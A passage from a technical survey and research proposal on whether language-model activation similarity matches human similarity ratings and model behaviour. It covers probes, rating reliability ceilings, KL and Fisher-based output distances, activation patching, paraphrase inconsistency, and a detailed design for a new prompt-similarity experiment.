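A poor score is even harder to interpret than a good one. Nikolaou and colleagues argue that missing information cannot explain a probe's failure, because activations are almost always lossless. For example, in six of eleven languages, Pimentel and colleagues' probes extracted less information about parts of speech from BERT than from fixed word vectors, with a shortfall of 0.13 bits in Turkish. They prove that BERT's activations cannot contain less of this information than the word vectors, so the shortfall must come from training the probes on limited data.

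Too little data is also a likely reason when a similarity measure fits its training pairs well but fails on new ones. If a plot of the score against the number of training pairs is still rising, more ratings would improve the result. The type of data matters as much as the amount. Fodor and colleagues' networks, for example, needed training examples of swapped roles to detect them.

If the measure cannot fit its training pairs, the cause is more likely to be the layer, the readout or a measure that is too simple. Because the readout alone can change a score so much, a failure with averaged tokens is weak evidence about the model. To check the set-up, one can train the same measure to predict something the activations surely contain, such as how many words two prompts share. If that also fails, the problem is probably the set-up.

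Noisy ratings limit the score as well. Even a perfect measure of the underlying similarity would reach a correlation of only about

highest possible correlation ≈ √(reliability of the ratings).

For STS3k, with about 20 ratings per pair and a reliability of 0.953, the limit is 0.98. With one rating per pair and a reliability of about 0.5, the limit would be 0.71, so a score of 0.65 would be close to the maximum even though it looks mediocre.

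### What the fitted weights reveal

A coordinate's weight depends partly on its scale, so a large weight alone doesn't show that the model stores meaning in that coordinate. If a coordinate's values are ten times smaller, its weight in a dot product has to be 100 times larger to have the same effect. Weights are therefore comparable only when the activations are standardised.

Even then, different weights can fit equally well. Suppose the second and third coordinates are always equal. The weights (1, 2, 0), (1, 0, 2) and (1, 1, 1) then give every pair of prompts the same score, so no amount of data can distinguish them. A penalty on squared weights selects (1, 1, 1) because 1² + 1² is less than 2², but this choice reflects the penalty rather than the model.

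Rotating the output of a linear map M leaves all distances unchanged, so the individual rows of M have no fixed meaning. The distances depend only on the product MᵀM. For activations with 4,096 coordinates, this matrix has about 8.4 million independent entries, so many different matrices will fit the ratings in STS-B equally well unless a penalty or a limit on dimensions narrows the choice.

Grammatical information is also spread across many coordinates, so examining them one at a time is a poor way to find it. In the study of random trees, a probe that could only weight BERT's original coordinates reached a correlation of 0.51 for grammatical distance, compared with 0.84 for one that could rotate the activations first. *The Low-Dimensional Linear Geometry of Contextualized Word Representations* finds that a probe restricted to individual neurons needs more than half of them to identify parts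 of speech.

*The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* recommends reporting all the explanations that fit instead of picking one. For a similarity measure, this could mean refitting it on different samples of prompts and checking which results stay the same. The weights may change completely while the scores for new prompts barely change, in which case the scores are the finding. If the similarity score for the booking and carpentry requests varies between refits, the ratings don't determine how much the request should count.

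Some properties of the fit are more stable than individual weights. They include the number of dimensions needed for a given score, how far the map departs from a uniform rescaling, and whether the map still works on another kind of prompt. None of them shows that the model uses the directions the measure found. Showing this would require changing the activations along those directions and observing what the model does.

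## Whether the model treats similar activations alike

A similarity measure can match human ratings while relying on activation directions that don't affect what the model writes. We have to compare the model's outputs to find out whether it treats two prompts alike.

### KL divergence between next-token distributions

The simplest definition of functional similarity compares the next-token probabilities that a model produces for two prompts. Suppose the vocabulary has only three words, with these invented probabilities for the first word of the reply:

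| Prompt | "Sure" | "Sorry" | "What" |
|---|---|---|---|
| Booking | 0.7 | 0.2 | 0.1 |
| Paraphrase | 0.6 | 0.3 | 0.1 |
| Carpentry | 0.1 | 0.8 | 0.1 |

The usual way to compare two distributions p and q is the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence:

KL(p ‖ q) = Σ pᵢ ln(pᵢ / qᵢ).

The KL divergence is zero when the distributions are identical, and it grows when q gives a low probability to words that are likely under p. For the booking request and its paraphrase, it is 0.7 ln(0.7/0.6) + 0.2 ln(0.2/0.3) + 0.1 ln 1 = 0.03. For the booking and carpentry prompts, it is 1.08. Swapping p and q changes 1.08 to 0.91, so researchers often average the two directions to get a symmetric score.

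Real paraphrases can differ as much as the booking and carpentry requests do here. *Causal Understanding by LLMs* (2025) compares the probabilities models give to multiple-choice answers for a question and its paraphrase. The divergence was below 0.15 for some models but above 0.5 for a Qwen model and above 1.0 for the Dolly models.

But the next token is only the start of a reply, so two opposite requests can have a divergence near zero if the model begins both replies with "Sure". For longer replies, researchers usually compare the final answers.

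### A distance that depends on the output

KL divergence also gives us a new distance between activations, which counts a change only as far as it affects the output. Let d be a small change to an activation. Before the model computes probabilities, it gives each token a score, called a logit. The change d alters these scores by approximately a = Jd, where the matrix J holds the effect of each coordinate of the activation on each token's score. The new probabilities are

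qᵢ = pᵢ exp(aᵢ) / Σⱼ pⱼ exp(aⱼ).

Putting this into the formula for KL divergence gives

KL(p ‖ q) = ln(Σ pᵢ exp(aᵢ)) − Σ pᵢaᵢ.

For small a, the logarithm is about Σ pᵢaᵢ + ½ [Σ pᵢaᵢ² − (Σ pᵢaᵢ)²]. The first term cancels, which leaves

KL(p ‖ q) ≈ ½ [Σ pᵢaᵢ² − (Σ pᵢaᵢ)²] = ½ dᵀJᵀFJd, with F = diag(p) − ppᵀ.

Here diag(p) is the matrix with the probabilities on its diagonal and zeros elsewhere, and F is the Fisher information matrix. The expression in square brackets is the probability-weighted variance of the score changes. A change to the activation therefore matters only if it raises the scores of some likely tokens more than others.

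Suppose an activation has two coordinates. Each unit of the first raises all three scores by 1, and each unit of the second raises the score of "Sure" by 1 and lowers that of "Sorry" by 1. Moving the booking request's activation by 10 along the first coordinate does not change the probabilities. For a move of 0.1 along the second, the formula gives a divergence of ½ (0.009 − 0.0025) = 0.0033, close to the exact value of 0.0031. The formula is accurate only for small changes. For a move of 2, it gives 1.3, about twice the exact value of 0.67.

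Wang, Zhao and colleagues (2026) prove in *FishBack* that the formula holds at intermediate layers, and show how uneven its weights are in real models. If JᵀFJ were a multiple of the identity matrix, the formula would amount to ordinary Euclidean distance. In GPT-2 Small, JᵀFJ differed from the closest such multiple by more than 97% at every layer they examined, and effectively only 2–17% of the 768 directions mattered. In the early and middle layers of Llama-3-8B and Qwen3-8B, the share of directions that effectively mattered was below 0.2%, or about eight of 4,096, although the approximation they used for these models could detect at most 50.

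Because so few directions affect the output, two activations can be far apart and give the same output, or close together and give different ones. *Latent Semantic Manifolds in Large Language Models* (2026) argues against Euclidean distance for this reason. *A Markov Categorical Framework for Language Modeling* (2025) proves that, at the last layer, the change in output cannot exceed a constant times the Euclidean distance, which limits how much the outputs of close activations can differ. But the constant depends on the direction that the output weights stretch most, so the limit may be too loose to be useful.

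The output-based distance can also disagree with human ratings. "What is 7 + 5?" and "What is 15 − 3?" are different questions but should make the same next token likely. A question and its French translation mean the same thing, but good replies to them start with different words.

#### A test on bank messages

In *Prompt Geometry*, Cavanagh, Hirst and colleagues (2026) tested how well several distances predict changes in output. They wrote messages to a fictional bank's chatbot, chose 200 of them, and made 50 variants of each by replacing one token with a similar one. Within each set of variants, they correlated the distance between two prompts with the symmetric KL divergence between their outputs. The local formula fails for large changes, so their best version adds up local distances along the straight line from one prompt to the other. The table gives the average Spearman correlations.

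| Distance | Qwen3-0.6B | GPT-2 Small |
|---|---|---|
| Cosine | 0.21 | 0.15 |
| Output-based, from one prompt | 0.40 | 0.40 |
| Output-based, average of both prompts | 0.56 | 0.50 |
| Output-based, along the line between them | 0.84 | 0.91 |

The comparison is somewhat unfair to cosine. Cavanagh and colleagues measured distances between token embeddings at the input, where the variants of a message were all about equally far apart, so the cosine distances carried little information. The success of the best version shows that small local effects add up to the whole change in output, but this version takes more computation than running both prompts and comparing the outputs directly.

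In the message "someone stole my card can you shut it down", replacing "you" with "Vous" made Qwen3-0.6B reply entirely in French, because its instructions were to answer in the customer's language. Of the message's 50 variants, this one changed the output the most, but it ranked only 32nd by Euclidean distance. Human raters would probably also call it a small change, since the customer is still asking for the same thing.

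### Stable regions

On the line between two prompts, the output changes much faster in some places than in others. Cavanagh and colleagues found the highest sensitivity near the middle, at about 1.6 times the level at the ends in Qwen3-0.6B and four times in GPT-2 Small. Janiak, Karwowski and colleagues (2024), in *Characterizing stable regions in the residual stream of LLMs*, had studied the same effect in activations after the first layer:

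1. Run prompts A and B, and save the last token's activation from each, a and b.
2. Run prompt A again, but replace its last token's activation with a + α(b − a), and increase α from 0 to 1.
3. At each step, measure how far the last token's activation after the final layer has moved from its original value.

One pair of prompts was "The house at the end of the street was very" and the same text ending in "was in". In Qwen2-0.5B, the output hardly changed at first, then jumped, then hardly changed again. Janiak and colleagues concluded that the two activations lie in separate stable regions, within which the output stays nearly the same. For "She opened the dusty book and a cloud of mist" and the same text ending in "dust", the output changed at a steady rate, which they took as a sign that both activations lie in one region. In tests on 1,000 pairs of unrelated ten-token extracts from books,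 the jumps became sharper with model size and training, and models with random weights had none.

The suggestion that the regions follow meaning rests on thin evidence, starting with six handmade pairs of prompts. In one of the "dissimilar" pairs, the prompts end in "to call her" and "to call him", which most people would consider similar. The likely next tokens differ ("mom" after the first, a full stop after the second), so the regions may follow the likely next token more than the meaning. In the larger sample, the pairs with the smoothest curves consistently had the same last token. One such pair ended in "And when the" and "how much I am in the", which have little else in common.

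This result is unsurprising, because after one layer the last token's activation probably still mostly reflects that token. The rest of the prompt was also unchanged from A, so the experiment could not test whether two whole prompts lie in the same region. The contrast between similar and dissimilar pairs was smaller in larger Qwen2 models, and Gemma models did not show the usual pattern.

**Where the boundaries come from.** Shinkle and Heimersheim (2025), in *Activation plateaus where and how they emerge*, repeated the experiment in GPT-2 Large and found that the flat stretches became flatter and the jumps sharper with each layer. The flat stretches disappeared when they held the MLP blocks' outputs constant, but holding the attention blocks' outputs constant made little difference. The MLP blocks were also most sensitive at the boundary. Under the output-based distance, J is small within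 a region and large at its edge.

Some similarity measures, including the distance given by a linear map, depend only on the difference between two activations. They cannot distinguish a pair inside one region from a pair on opposite sides of a boundary if the difference is the same in both pairs.

In *Evidence for feature-specific error correction in LLMs*, Ferreira da Silva and Heimersheim (2026) tested whether changes to activations matter more in meaningful directions. They used six models, including Gemma-2-9B. They built directions from pairs of prompts that differ in one respect, such as "He ran home" and "She ran home", and turned early activations towards them. Small turns had little effect on later layers. Turning towards a single direction, such as gender or wealth, took effect at a smaller angle than turning towards a mixture of two.

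To measure the difference, they assumed that the effect depends on w₁|d₁|ᵏ + w₂|d₂|ᵏ, where d₁ and d₂ are the amounts of change along two directions. If k is 2, a mixture is as effective as a single direction. The value of k was about 2.0 for random directions and for differences between unrelated prompts, while the median for the meaningful directions was 2.3. With k = 2.3, an even mixture must go about 5% further than a single direction to have the same effect. The advantage of single meaningful directions over mixtures was consistent but small, though it could be larger for directions that match the model's own features more exactly. Ferreira da Silva and Heimersheim think the resistance to small changes may help the model correct errors, but say it could also be a general robustness acquired in training.

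### A model's activations and its own choices

In *From Associations to Activations*, Schiekiera and colleagues compared activations with behaviour on a much larger scale. They collected 17.5 million trials from eight instruction-tuned models, using 5,000 nouns and two tasks. In the forced-choice task, a model received a noun and selected the two most related nouns from a list of 16. Each noun had 313 such trials, which together covered every other noun. In the free-association task, the model produced five words associated with a noun, and the researchers repeated this 126 times per noun.

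They counted two nouns as similar in behaviour if the model gave similar responses to both. For example, "chair" and "sofa" would be similar if the model often chose "table" and "cushion" for both. They then used representational similarity analysis to compare these similarities with the cosines between centred activations. The table gives the average correlation over all models, layers and readouts.

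| Compared with the model's activations | Correlation |
|---|---|
| Activations of the other seven models | 0.74 |
| Its own forced choices | 0.43 |
| FastText word vectors | 0.20 |
| Its own free associations | 0.18 |
| BERT activations | 0.11 |

The forced-choice result is good evidence that nouns with similar activations tend to lead to similar choices. The match was much weaker among close neighbours. Only about one of a noun's five nearest nouns was the same whether nearness was measured by activations or by choices. The low figure for free association may come from the task, because answers can be any word and so even closely related nouns may share few responses.

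Other models' activations predicted the structure of the model's activations better than its own choices did, which suggests that much of this structure is common to models trained on similar text. The choices contained some information specific to the model. For nouns left out of the fitting, adding the choices raised the share of variation explained from 56.9% to 58.7%.

The layer that best matched the forced choices depended on the readout. When the activation came from a single prompt focused on the noun, such as "What is the meaning of the word …?", the match peaked at about 30% of the model's depth. When Schiekiera and colleagues averaged the noun's activations over 50 ordinary sentences, the peak moved to about 72%. They suggest that averaging mixes different senses and topics, which weakens the signal from the word itself. A researcher who used only one readout could conclude that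 word meaning belongs to the early layers or to the late ones, depending on which readout they chose.

Schiekiera and colleagues call their results correlational because they didn't change any activations. Patterns in the training text, such as which words occur together, could have shaped both the activations and the choices, even if the model doesn't use the measured similarity between activations to choose. The researchers propose to modify or remove particular activations and check whether the choices shift as predicted.

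### Similar representations and unfamiliar inputs

Models with similar representations on familiar inputs can still behave differently on new ones. Friedman, Lampinen and colleagues (2023), in *Comparing Representational and Functional Similarity in Small Transformer Language Models*, trained two-layer models to close brackets correctly in strings such as "([])[]". They trained three models at each of five sizes, starting from different random weights, and compared the vectors that the second attention block uses to find the matching bracket. These vectors were more alike among the larger models. But on strings with deeper nesting than the training data, the larger models agreed less often about which bracket comes next than the smaller ones did.

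This experiment compares models rather than prompts. Two models can use similar vectors differently because their later layers differ. Two prompts in one model go through the same later layers, so identical activations at every position would guarantee identical outputs. Still, the experiment suggests that a similarity measure for prompts should be tested on unfamiliar kinds of prompt and on more than one part of the model. Here, similarity between the outputs of the second MLP block followed the agreement in predictions more closely than similarity between the attention vectors did.

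The same weakness appeared when Ho predicted models' answers about their character by averaging the stored results for the most similar questions, giving closer ones more weight. Excluding neighbours with a cosine similarity above 0.9 made the predictions only slightly worse, and excluding those above 0.8 lowered the correlation by about 0.20. The method therefore still worked without near-duplicates.

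Ho then put "Hitler mode:" before every question. Stored answers to the ordinary questions now predicted most models' answers poorly, and some correlations became negative for questions about agreeableness. The average similarity to the nearest stored question also fell from about 0.9 to 0.7, so the drop could at least have served as a warning.

Predictions recovered when Ho stored answers to other questions with the same prefix and used averaged activations from layer 0 to find neighbours. But every question had the same prefix, so these activations probably still ranked the questions by wording, much as before. The new stored answers are enough to explain the recovery. Ho did not test later layers, where the prefix might have separated questions that the model answers differently.

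### Paraphrases that change the answer

If prompts with the same meaning were also functionally similar, rewording a question would not change whether the model gets it right. In *Same Question, Different Answers*, Faghih, Cheng and colleagues (2026) tested 13 models on factual questions and mathematics problems. GPT-4.1-mini wrote several paraphrases of each question, and two automatic checks removed those that might have changed the meaning. The researchers turned off random sampling, so differences between answers had to come from the wording.

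Average accuracy usually changed by no more than five percentage points, but results on individual questions changed much more. In the worst cases, the original wording gave a different result from the most common one across paraphrases on about 23% of questions, and up to 47% of the paraphrase sets contained conflicting results. GPT-3.5's accuracy on a set of factual questions, for example, fell by only 2.3 points, although its result changed on 21.8% of them.

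Some of this instability may be less serious than it looks, because on factual questions a change from a wrong answer to a refusal counts as a conflict. People also disagreed with the checks on 2–8% of the paraphrases they reviewed, so a few paraphrases may have asked something different. The newest models tested were GPT-4.1 and Qwen3, and later ones may be more consistent. But *Position* (2026), which argues for training models to be self-consistent, still describes such failures as frequent in state-of-the-art models.

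Two other studies found little effect of wording. *When Protection Overrides Consequences* (2026) reports no reliable change in how often models put a particular subject first in a decision, across 262 reworded prompts and four models. This overall rate could stay the same even if individual answers changed. In *Global Automation Atlas* (2026), a model rates how exposed work tasks are to automation. Under three rewordings of its instructions, 99.8% of 1,000 tasks stayed within one level, although the exact level was less stable. Models may therefore be fairly consistent on graded judgments but much less so on questions near the limit of what they can answer.

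A model can give different answers to two prompts without an obvious difference in their activations. *Repeated-Token Counting Reveals a Dissociation Between Representations and Outputs* (2026) tests five ways of asking Llama-3.2-3B to count repeated tokens. The right answer was 10, and the model gave 14 for one wording, 8 for two and 10 for two. Just before layer 26, feeding the intermediate vector straight into the output step gave "10" both for the wording that led to 14 and for one that led to the right answer. The two activations matched on the count, the most relevant respect, so they must have differed in some other respect, or the prompts must have differed at other positions.

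### Swapping activations between prompts

Activation patching can show which differences between activations affect the model's answer. *PatchLens* (2026) explains it with the prompts "The Eiffel Tower is in" and "The Colosseum is in". We run the first prompt and save one activation, then run the second prompt with the saved activation in place of its own. If the answer moves from "Rome" towards "Paris", that activation was enough to carry the difference. If the answer stays the same, the relevant information was somewhere else.

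To score a swap, *Logical Judgments Under Pressure* (2026) uses the share of the difference that it removes. For two paraphrases that lead to different answers, let M be the score of "Sure" minus the score of "Sorry". Suppose M is 2 for the booking request, −1 for its paraphrase, and 1.4 for the paraphrase with the booking request's activation. Then

R = (M_paraphrase − M_swapped) / (M_paraphrase − M_booking) = (−1 − 1.4) / (−1 − 2) = 0.8,

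so this one activation accounts for most of the difference. If a learned measure had rated the two activations as nearly identical, it would have missed something that the model uses.

When the booking request and its paraphrase already lead to the same answer, swapping their activations could change nothing either because the activations are interchangeable or because the model doesn't use that position. Swapping in the carpentry request's activation would help distinguish these cases. If the carpentry activation changes the answer and the paraphrase's doesn't, the model treats the booking request and its paraphrase alike at that position, and this would be more direct evidence than any cosine similarity.

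*Divergent large language model predictions from convergent representations in ambiguous word pairs* (2026) applies such swaps to words in different contexts, in GPT-2 Small, Llama-3.2-3B and Qwen2.5-32B. The final-layer activations looked similar, but swapping them moved the predictions towards the other context, so small differences in activations can have large effects on predictions. Part of this result is automatic, because a swap just before the output step nearly replaces one set of predictions with the other. *Logical Judgments Under Pressure* leaves out the final layer for this reason. Swaps at earlier layers are more informative, and in Llama-3.2-3B they also had a substantial effect from the middle layers onwards.

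Prompts of different lengths are harder to compare because only their last tokens have an obvious match. *Understanding the Impact of Linguistic Realization Choices on LLM Stance* (2026) uses patching on controlled rewrites that keep the meaning but shift the model's stance. These rewrites can change one feature of the wording at a time, so an activation swap is easier to interpret than with free paraphrases.

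### Removing what a learned measure relies on

To test the learned measure itself, we can remove only the direction it relies on instead of swapping the whole activation. Acevedo and colleagues removed average meaning vectors in DeepSeek-V3 in the same way. If the measure is a linear map with several dimensions, we remove all the directions that affect its score. We would then let the model continue from the changed activation and look at its output, which Acevedo and colleagues did not do.

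| Result of removing the direction | What it would suggest |
|---|---|
| Outputs for booking and carpentry become alike, and other prompts barely change | The model uses the direction to tell the two requests apart |
| Outputs change no more than after removing a control direction | The measure reads information that the model doesn't use at that point |
| Outputs get worse for every kind of prompt | The direction matters, but not specifically for similarity |

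The second result would need care. The model might recover the information from other tokens, so the removal should cover every position. The change might also be too small to move the activation out of a stable region, so even an important direction would seem to have no effect. Increasing the change in steps would test for this.

The choice of control direction also matters. Moving an activation in a random direction changes a model's output less than moving it towards another real activation, so almost any learned direction would look important compared with a random one. Ferreira da Silva and Heimersheim used a stricter control, the average difference between randomly paired prompts.

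Instead of removing the direction, we can also exchange it. With w for the direction, scaled to length 1, and x and y for the activations of two prompts,

x + (w · (y − x)) w

gives x the same value as y along w and leaves everything else alone. Suppose the three coordinates are topic, request and wording, as in the earlier example. The booking request is (1, 1, 3), and a reworded carpentry request is (1, −1, −3). Exchanging only the second coordinate turns the booking request into (1, −1, 3). If the model then replies about building a table, the direction carries the request whatever the wording. If it still replies about a restaurant, the measure may have found a direction that predicts people's ratings without guiding the model's answer.

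## A complete test, from prompts to conclusions

The experiment below is a proposal, and no one has reported running it. It tests whether prompts that make the same request have closer activations than prompts with nearly the same words, and how much training a similarity measure needs to show this. A team of two or three people could run it on a recent open-weight model such as Qwen3.6-35B-A3B, whose 35 billion parameters take up about 70 gigabytes at 16 bits each. Repeating it on a model from another company would show whether the result is specific to one model.

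### Prompts that separate the request from the wording

In most rated datasets, sentences with similar meanings also have many words in common. Abdalla, Vishnubhotla and Mohammad (2021), in *What Makes Sentences Semantically Related?*, had people judge how related 5,500 pairs of sentences were. These judgments had a Spearman correlation of 0.57 with the Dice coefficient, a simple measure of word overlap:

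overlap = 2 × (distinct words in both) / (distinct words in A + distinct words in B).

STS-B has the same problem. Pairs rated 3 or higher share more than six words on average, while lower-rated pairs share fewer than four, according to *Contextualizing the Limits of Model & Evaluation Dataset Curation* (2023). The new prompts should avoid this correlation by including every level of word overlap for each kind of request pair.

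| Request | Word overlap | Example pair | Dice |
|---|---|---|---|
| Same | High | "Can you book me a table for two tonight?" / "Could you book me a table for two tonight?" | 0.89 |
| Same | Low | "Can you book me a table for two tonight?" / "Please reserve dinner this evening for my partner and me." | 0.21 |
| Different | High | "Can you book me a table for two tonight?" / "Can you build me a table for two tonight?" | 0.89 |
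| Different | Low | "Can you book me a table for two tonight?" / "Please make dining furniture this evening for my partner and me." | 0.20 |

The prompts come in families of six. Each family has two requests, such as booking and carpentry, and three versions of each: an original, a slight rewording and a paraphrase. The team forms eight pairs from them, two for each row of the table:

- Same request, high overlap: each original with its slight rewording.
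- Same request, low overlap: each original with its paraphrase.
- Different request, high overlap: the two originals, and the two slight rewordings.
- Different request, low overlap: each original with the other request's paraphrase.

Every prompt then appears in as many same-request pairs as different-request pairs, so a measure cannot predict the type of pair from one prompt alone.

Two hundred families give 1,200 prompts and 1,600 pairs. The difference between the two requests should vary from family to family. It could be the action (book or build), its direction (book or cancel), the roles ("Email Ana about Ben" or "Email Ben about Ana") or a condition (with or without nuts). STS3k can't replace these prompts because it contains only statements.

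The key comparison is whether a measure scores an original as more similar to its paraphrase than to the other original. Each family provides two such comparisons, for 400 in total. A measure that counts shared words will get nearly all of them wrong, and one that assigns scores at random will get about half right.

The team should also use STS-B, as extra training data and for comparison with earlier work. *Space Decomposition for Sentence Embedding* (2024) points out that STS-B consists largely of pairs from the 2012 to 2016 competitions, so after training on STS-B, the team should not treat those competitions as new test material. This overlap weakens an earlier result by Ulanovski and colleagues, who trained on STS-B and found an improvement on STS 2014. The STS-B training set contains at least 750 of the 3,750 pairs in STS 2014.

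Translations would be a useful addition because they keep the request but share almost no words with the original. *LinguaMap* (2026) uses translated pairs to compare averaged activations at every layer, including the embedding layer.

### Human ratings and the ceiling they set

Raters score each pair from 0 to 5 on the question "How similar are these two prompts in what they ask for?" If the question asked only about similarity in general, raters would have to decide for themselves whether wording counts. The choice of question can change the results considerably. Abdalla and colleagues collected relatedness judgments for 250 STS pairs and compared the ranking by relatedness with the ranking by STS score, within bands one point wide on the STS scale. They report correlations from 0.19 to 0.49. Narrow bands lower any correlation, but these still suggest that the order of pairs with similar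 STS scores depends on what people are asked.

Twenty ratings per pair would be enough. For STS3k, two people's ratings correlate at only about 0.5. If that holds here, the average of k ratings has

reliability = 0.5k / (1 + 0.5(k − 1)).

The ceiling for any measure is the square root of this reliability. To see why, suppose the average rating is a value t that reflects people's common view, plus independent noise e. For any measure m,

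corr(m, t + e) = corr(m, t) × √reliability.

The formula is exact for Pearson correlation and approximate for Spearman.

| Ratings per pair | Reliability | Highest possible correlation |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.50 | 0.71 |
| 5 | 0.83 | 0.91 |
| 10 | 0.91 | 0.95 |
| 20 | 0.95 | 0.98 |

Dividing a score by the ceiling estimates what the score would be without rating noise. With five ratings per pair, the ceiling is 0.91, so a score of 0.80 becomes 0.80 / 0.91 = 0.88. *Vision Models Predict Urban Scene Appraisal with Limited Neural Alignment* (2026) applies this correction to brain recordings. It corrects only for noise in the recordings, because a model's similarities are calculated from the input and have no measurement noise.

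The team should estimate reliability from its own ratings rather than assume 0.5. Abdalla and colleagues randomly split the judgments in half, correlated the scores from the two halves, and averaged the correlation over 1,000 splits. Because each score uses only half the ratings, a correlation of r between halves implies a reliability of 2r / (1 + r) for the full set.

Another common method correlates each rater's scores with the group average. The average must exclude that rater, because otherwise pure noise produces a correlation of about 1/√n, which is 0.22 for 20 raters and 0.45 for five.

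**Disagreement between raters can be informative.** *Collective Human Opinions in Semantic Textual Similarity* (Wang, Tao and colleagues, 2023) reports 15 new ratings for the STS-B pair about a man, a dog and a canoe. The average was 1.7, close to the published 1.8, but individual ratings ranged from 0 to 3.5. If some raters give credit for shared words and others don't, the average may describe neither group. The team running the test should publish the individual ratings and also report results for the pairs on which raters agree.

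STS-B's individual ratings are not available, so its ceiling cannot be calculated directly. Having ten people rate 200 of its test pairs again would give an estimate.

The 1,600 pairs need 32,000 ratings. For STS3k, Fodor and colleagues paid each person £4.50 to rate 110 pairs and ten attention checks, which took about 25 minutes. At that rate, the team would need about 300 people and £1,350, plus the platform's fees. Each attention check paired a sentence with itself or with a nonsensical sentence, and Fodor and colleagues excluded the 22 people who failed more than one check.

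Best–worst scaling would need fewer judgments. Raters see four pairs at once and pick the most and least similar, which settles five of the six possible comparisons. With the numbers Abdalla and colleagues used, two people would judge each of 3,200 sets of four, for a total of 6,400 judgments. In an experiment on the emotional tone of words, *Best-Worst Scaling More Reliable than Rating Scales* (2017) finds that the method reaches a reliability of 0.95 with 30% of the judgments a rating scale needs. But each pair's score depends on the other pairs in the collection, so ratings are more practical if the team wants to add pairs later.

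### What to save, compute and fit

1. **Run each prompt separately** in the model's chat format, and save the activations at the embedding layer and after every later layer.
2. **Use four readouts:** the prompt's last token, the average over the prompt's tokens, the last token of the chat format, and the last token of a "means in one word" template.
3. **Compute four raw measures:** cosine, cosine after centring, cosine after standardising, and Euclidean distance.
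4. **Fit four learned measures,** from least to most flexible: one non-negative weight per coordinate, a linear map to 16 or 64 dimensions, a small network applied to each activation, and a network that takes both activations at once. The linear map should have a penalty that keeps it close to the original cosines.
5. **Choose the layer, readout and other settings** for each measure on validation pairs, then score the test pairs once.
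6. **Compare the model's replies** to the two prompts in each pair.

The last token of the chat format, just before the model's reply, is the same for every prompt, so using it avoids comparing a question mark with a full stop. The average over tokens should leave out the chat format's tokens, because the first token of the input often has massive activations.

For a model with 48 layers and 4,096 numbers per activation, the four readouts take up about 1.6 megabytes per prompt, or roughly 30 gigabytes for both datasets. The team can then fit all the measures without running the language model again.

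For the new prompts, the team divides the 200 families into five groups of 40. In each of five rounds, it trains on three groups, chooses settings on the fourth and tests on the fifth, so every family is used for testing once. Each group should have its own raters, so that no rater influences both the training and the test scores. STS-B comes with separate validation and test pairs. Cer and colleagues advise using the test set sparingly, and only once the design and settings are final.

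To compare outputs, the team samples ten replies to each prompt and calculates how much less likely each reply would be after the other prompt:

gap = ln P(reply | its own prompt) − ln P(reply | other prompt).

If the log probability of a reply is −20 after the booking request and −65 after the carpentry request, the gap is 45. The average gap over many replies estimates the KL divergence between the model's distributions of complete replies to the two requests, so it includes differences that appear after a shared opening such as "Sure". The team averages both directions of the divergence, then checks whether pairs with high similarity scores have small gaps. Swapping activations along the learned directions would test whether the model uses those directions.

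### Keeping test prompts out of the training data

If a prompt appears in both training and test pairs, the measure can learn that pairs containing it tend to get low ratings, and predict those ratings without comparing the two prompts in each pair.

In *Selection Bias Explorations and Debias Methods for Natural Language Sentence Matching Datasets*, Zhang, Bai and colleagues (2019) used such patterns to predict whether two questions from the website Quora were duplicates. They ignored the text and used only how often each question occurred in the dataset and how many other questions both had been paired with. They were right 79.6% of the time, against 50% for guessing and 82.6% for a neural network given the text. The effect was much smaller in SICK (55.5% against 50.3%). A network trained on the Quora data also learned the pattern. When Zhang and colleagues paired questions with themselves,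 it gave lower duplicate scores to those that had occurred only once.

Similar shortcuts affect predictions of which drugs act on which proteins. Ahmadian, Paoli and Montazeri (2026), in *Reliable evaluation and learning in multi-input biological association prediction*, found that baselines using only one member of each pair performed about as well as leading models, but fell close to chance on test sets in which each drug and protein had about as many positive as negative pairs. The families of six prompts follow the same balancing principle.

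As a check, the team can train this kind of baseline on the activation of only one prompt from each pair. If it predicts the test ratings, it is relying on something other than similarity.

Splitting the data by sentence keeps test sentences out of training, which removing duplicate pairs does not guarantee. *Annotating Training Data for Conditional Semantic Textual Similarity Measurement* reports that only 0.38% of test pairs in the conditional STS dataset also occur in training, but 27.08% of test sentences do. *An integration of deep learning with feature embedding for protein–protein interaction prediction* groups test pairs by whether both, one or neither of their members occur in the training data. Only the last group tests a measure on entirely new items.

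For the new prompts, keeping each family together is sufficient. For STS-B, the team should delete every training pair that contains a validation or test sentence, and every validation pair that contains a test sentence. For a dataset without fixed splits, it can proceed as follows:

1. Link two sentences if they form a pair or are almost identical.
2. Put all sentences connected by links, directly or through others, into one group.
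3. Assign each group as a whole to training, validation or testing.

If the pairs are A–B, B–C and D–E, A, B and C have to stay together, while D and E can go elsewhere. *Memorization vs. Generalization* (2021) reports that comparing word counts is adequate for finding near-duplicates. A trained similarity model might find more, but using one here would be somewhat circular.

The means and standard deviations used for centring and standardising should also come from the training prompts alone. *From Associations to Activations* computes its means this way in its held-out-words test.

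A score above the rating ceiling can also reveal leakage. In Peterson and colleagues' study of photographs, the fitted R² for furniture slightly exceeded the human reliability of 0.65, but only when the same images appeared in both training and test pairs.

**Splitting by topic.** New prompts may still be easy if their topics are familiar, so the team also tests on new topics. It writes 20 families on each of ten topics, such as restaurants, travel and programming, and holds out two topics for testing in each round. If scores fall sharply, the measure has learned what matters in particular topics instead of a general sense of similarity. For STS-B, the team can train on 3,749 pairs from news and forum posts and test on 525 pairs from captions.

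The hardest version of the test is to train the similarity measure on STS-B alone and test it on the new prompts. If the measure fails, that would not show that the activations lack the information, because STS-B contains few pairs in which one word changes the request.

### Baselines

| Baseline | What it tests |
|---|---|
| Word overlap (Dice) | Whether counting shared words would explain the result |
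| Averaged word vectors, including the model's own embeddings | Whether word meanings without context would explain it |
| A dedicated embedding model | How well a system built to compare texts can match the ratings |
| The model's own stated rating, from 0 to 5 | Whether the model can judge similarity when both prompts are in front of it |

Beating the first two baselines rules out simple explanations based on words. This may be hard on STS-B, where averaged word vectors do well. But averaged word vectors failed on the adversarial pairs of STS3k, so they should also do badly on the key comparisons.

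The other two baselines are more useful as reference points. If the dedicated embedding model does well and every measure on the activations does badly, the ratings are predictable from the text, and the problem lies with the activations, the readouts or the training. To test whether the activations add anything, the team fits a regression that predicts the ratings from all the text baselines, then adds the activation measure and checks whether predictions for new prompts improve.

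For the stated rating, the team should give the model each pair in both orders and average the two answers. If these ratings match people's but the cosines don't, the model can work out the similarity when asked, even though it doesn't place the two prompts close together when it processes them separately. STS-B has been public since 2017, so its scores may be in the model's training data, a problem the new prompts avoid.

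Control tasks and an untrained copy of the network complete the set. They test whether a learned measure could have created the similarity itself.

### Confidence intervals and many layers

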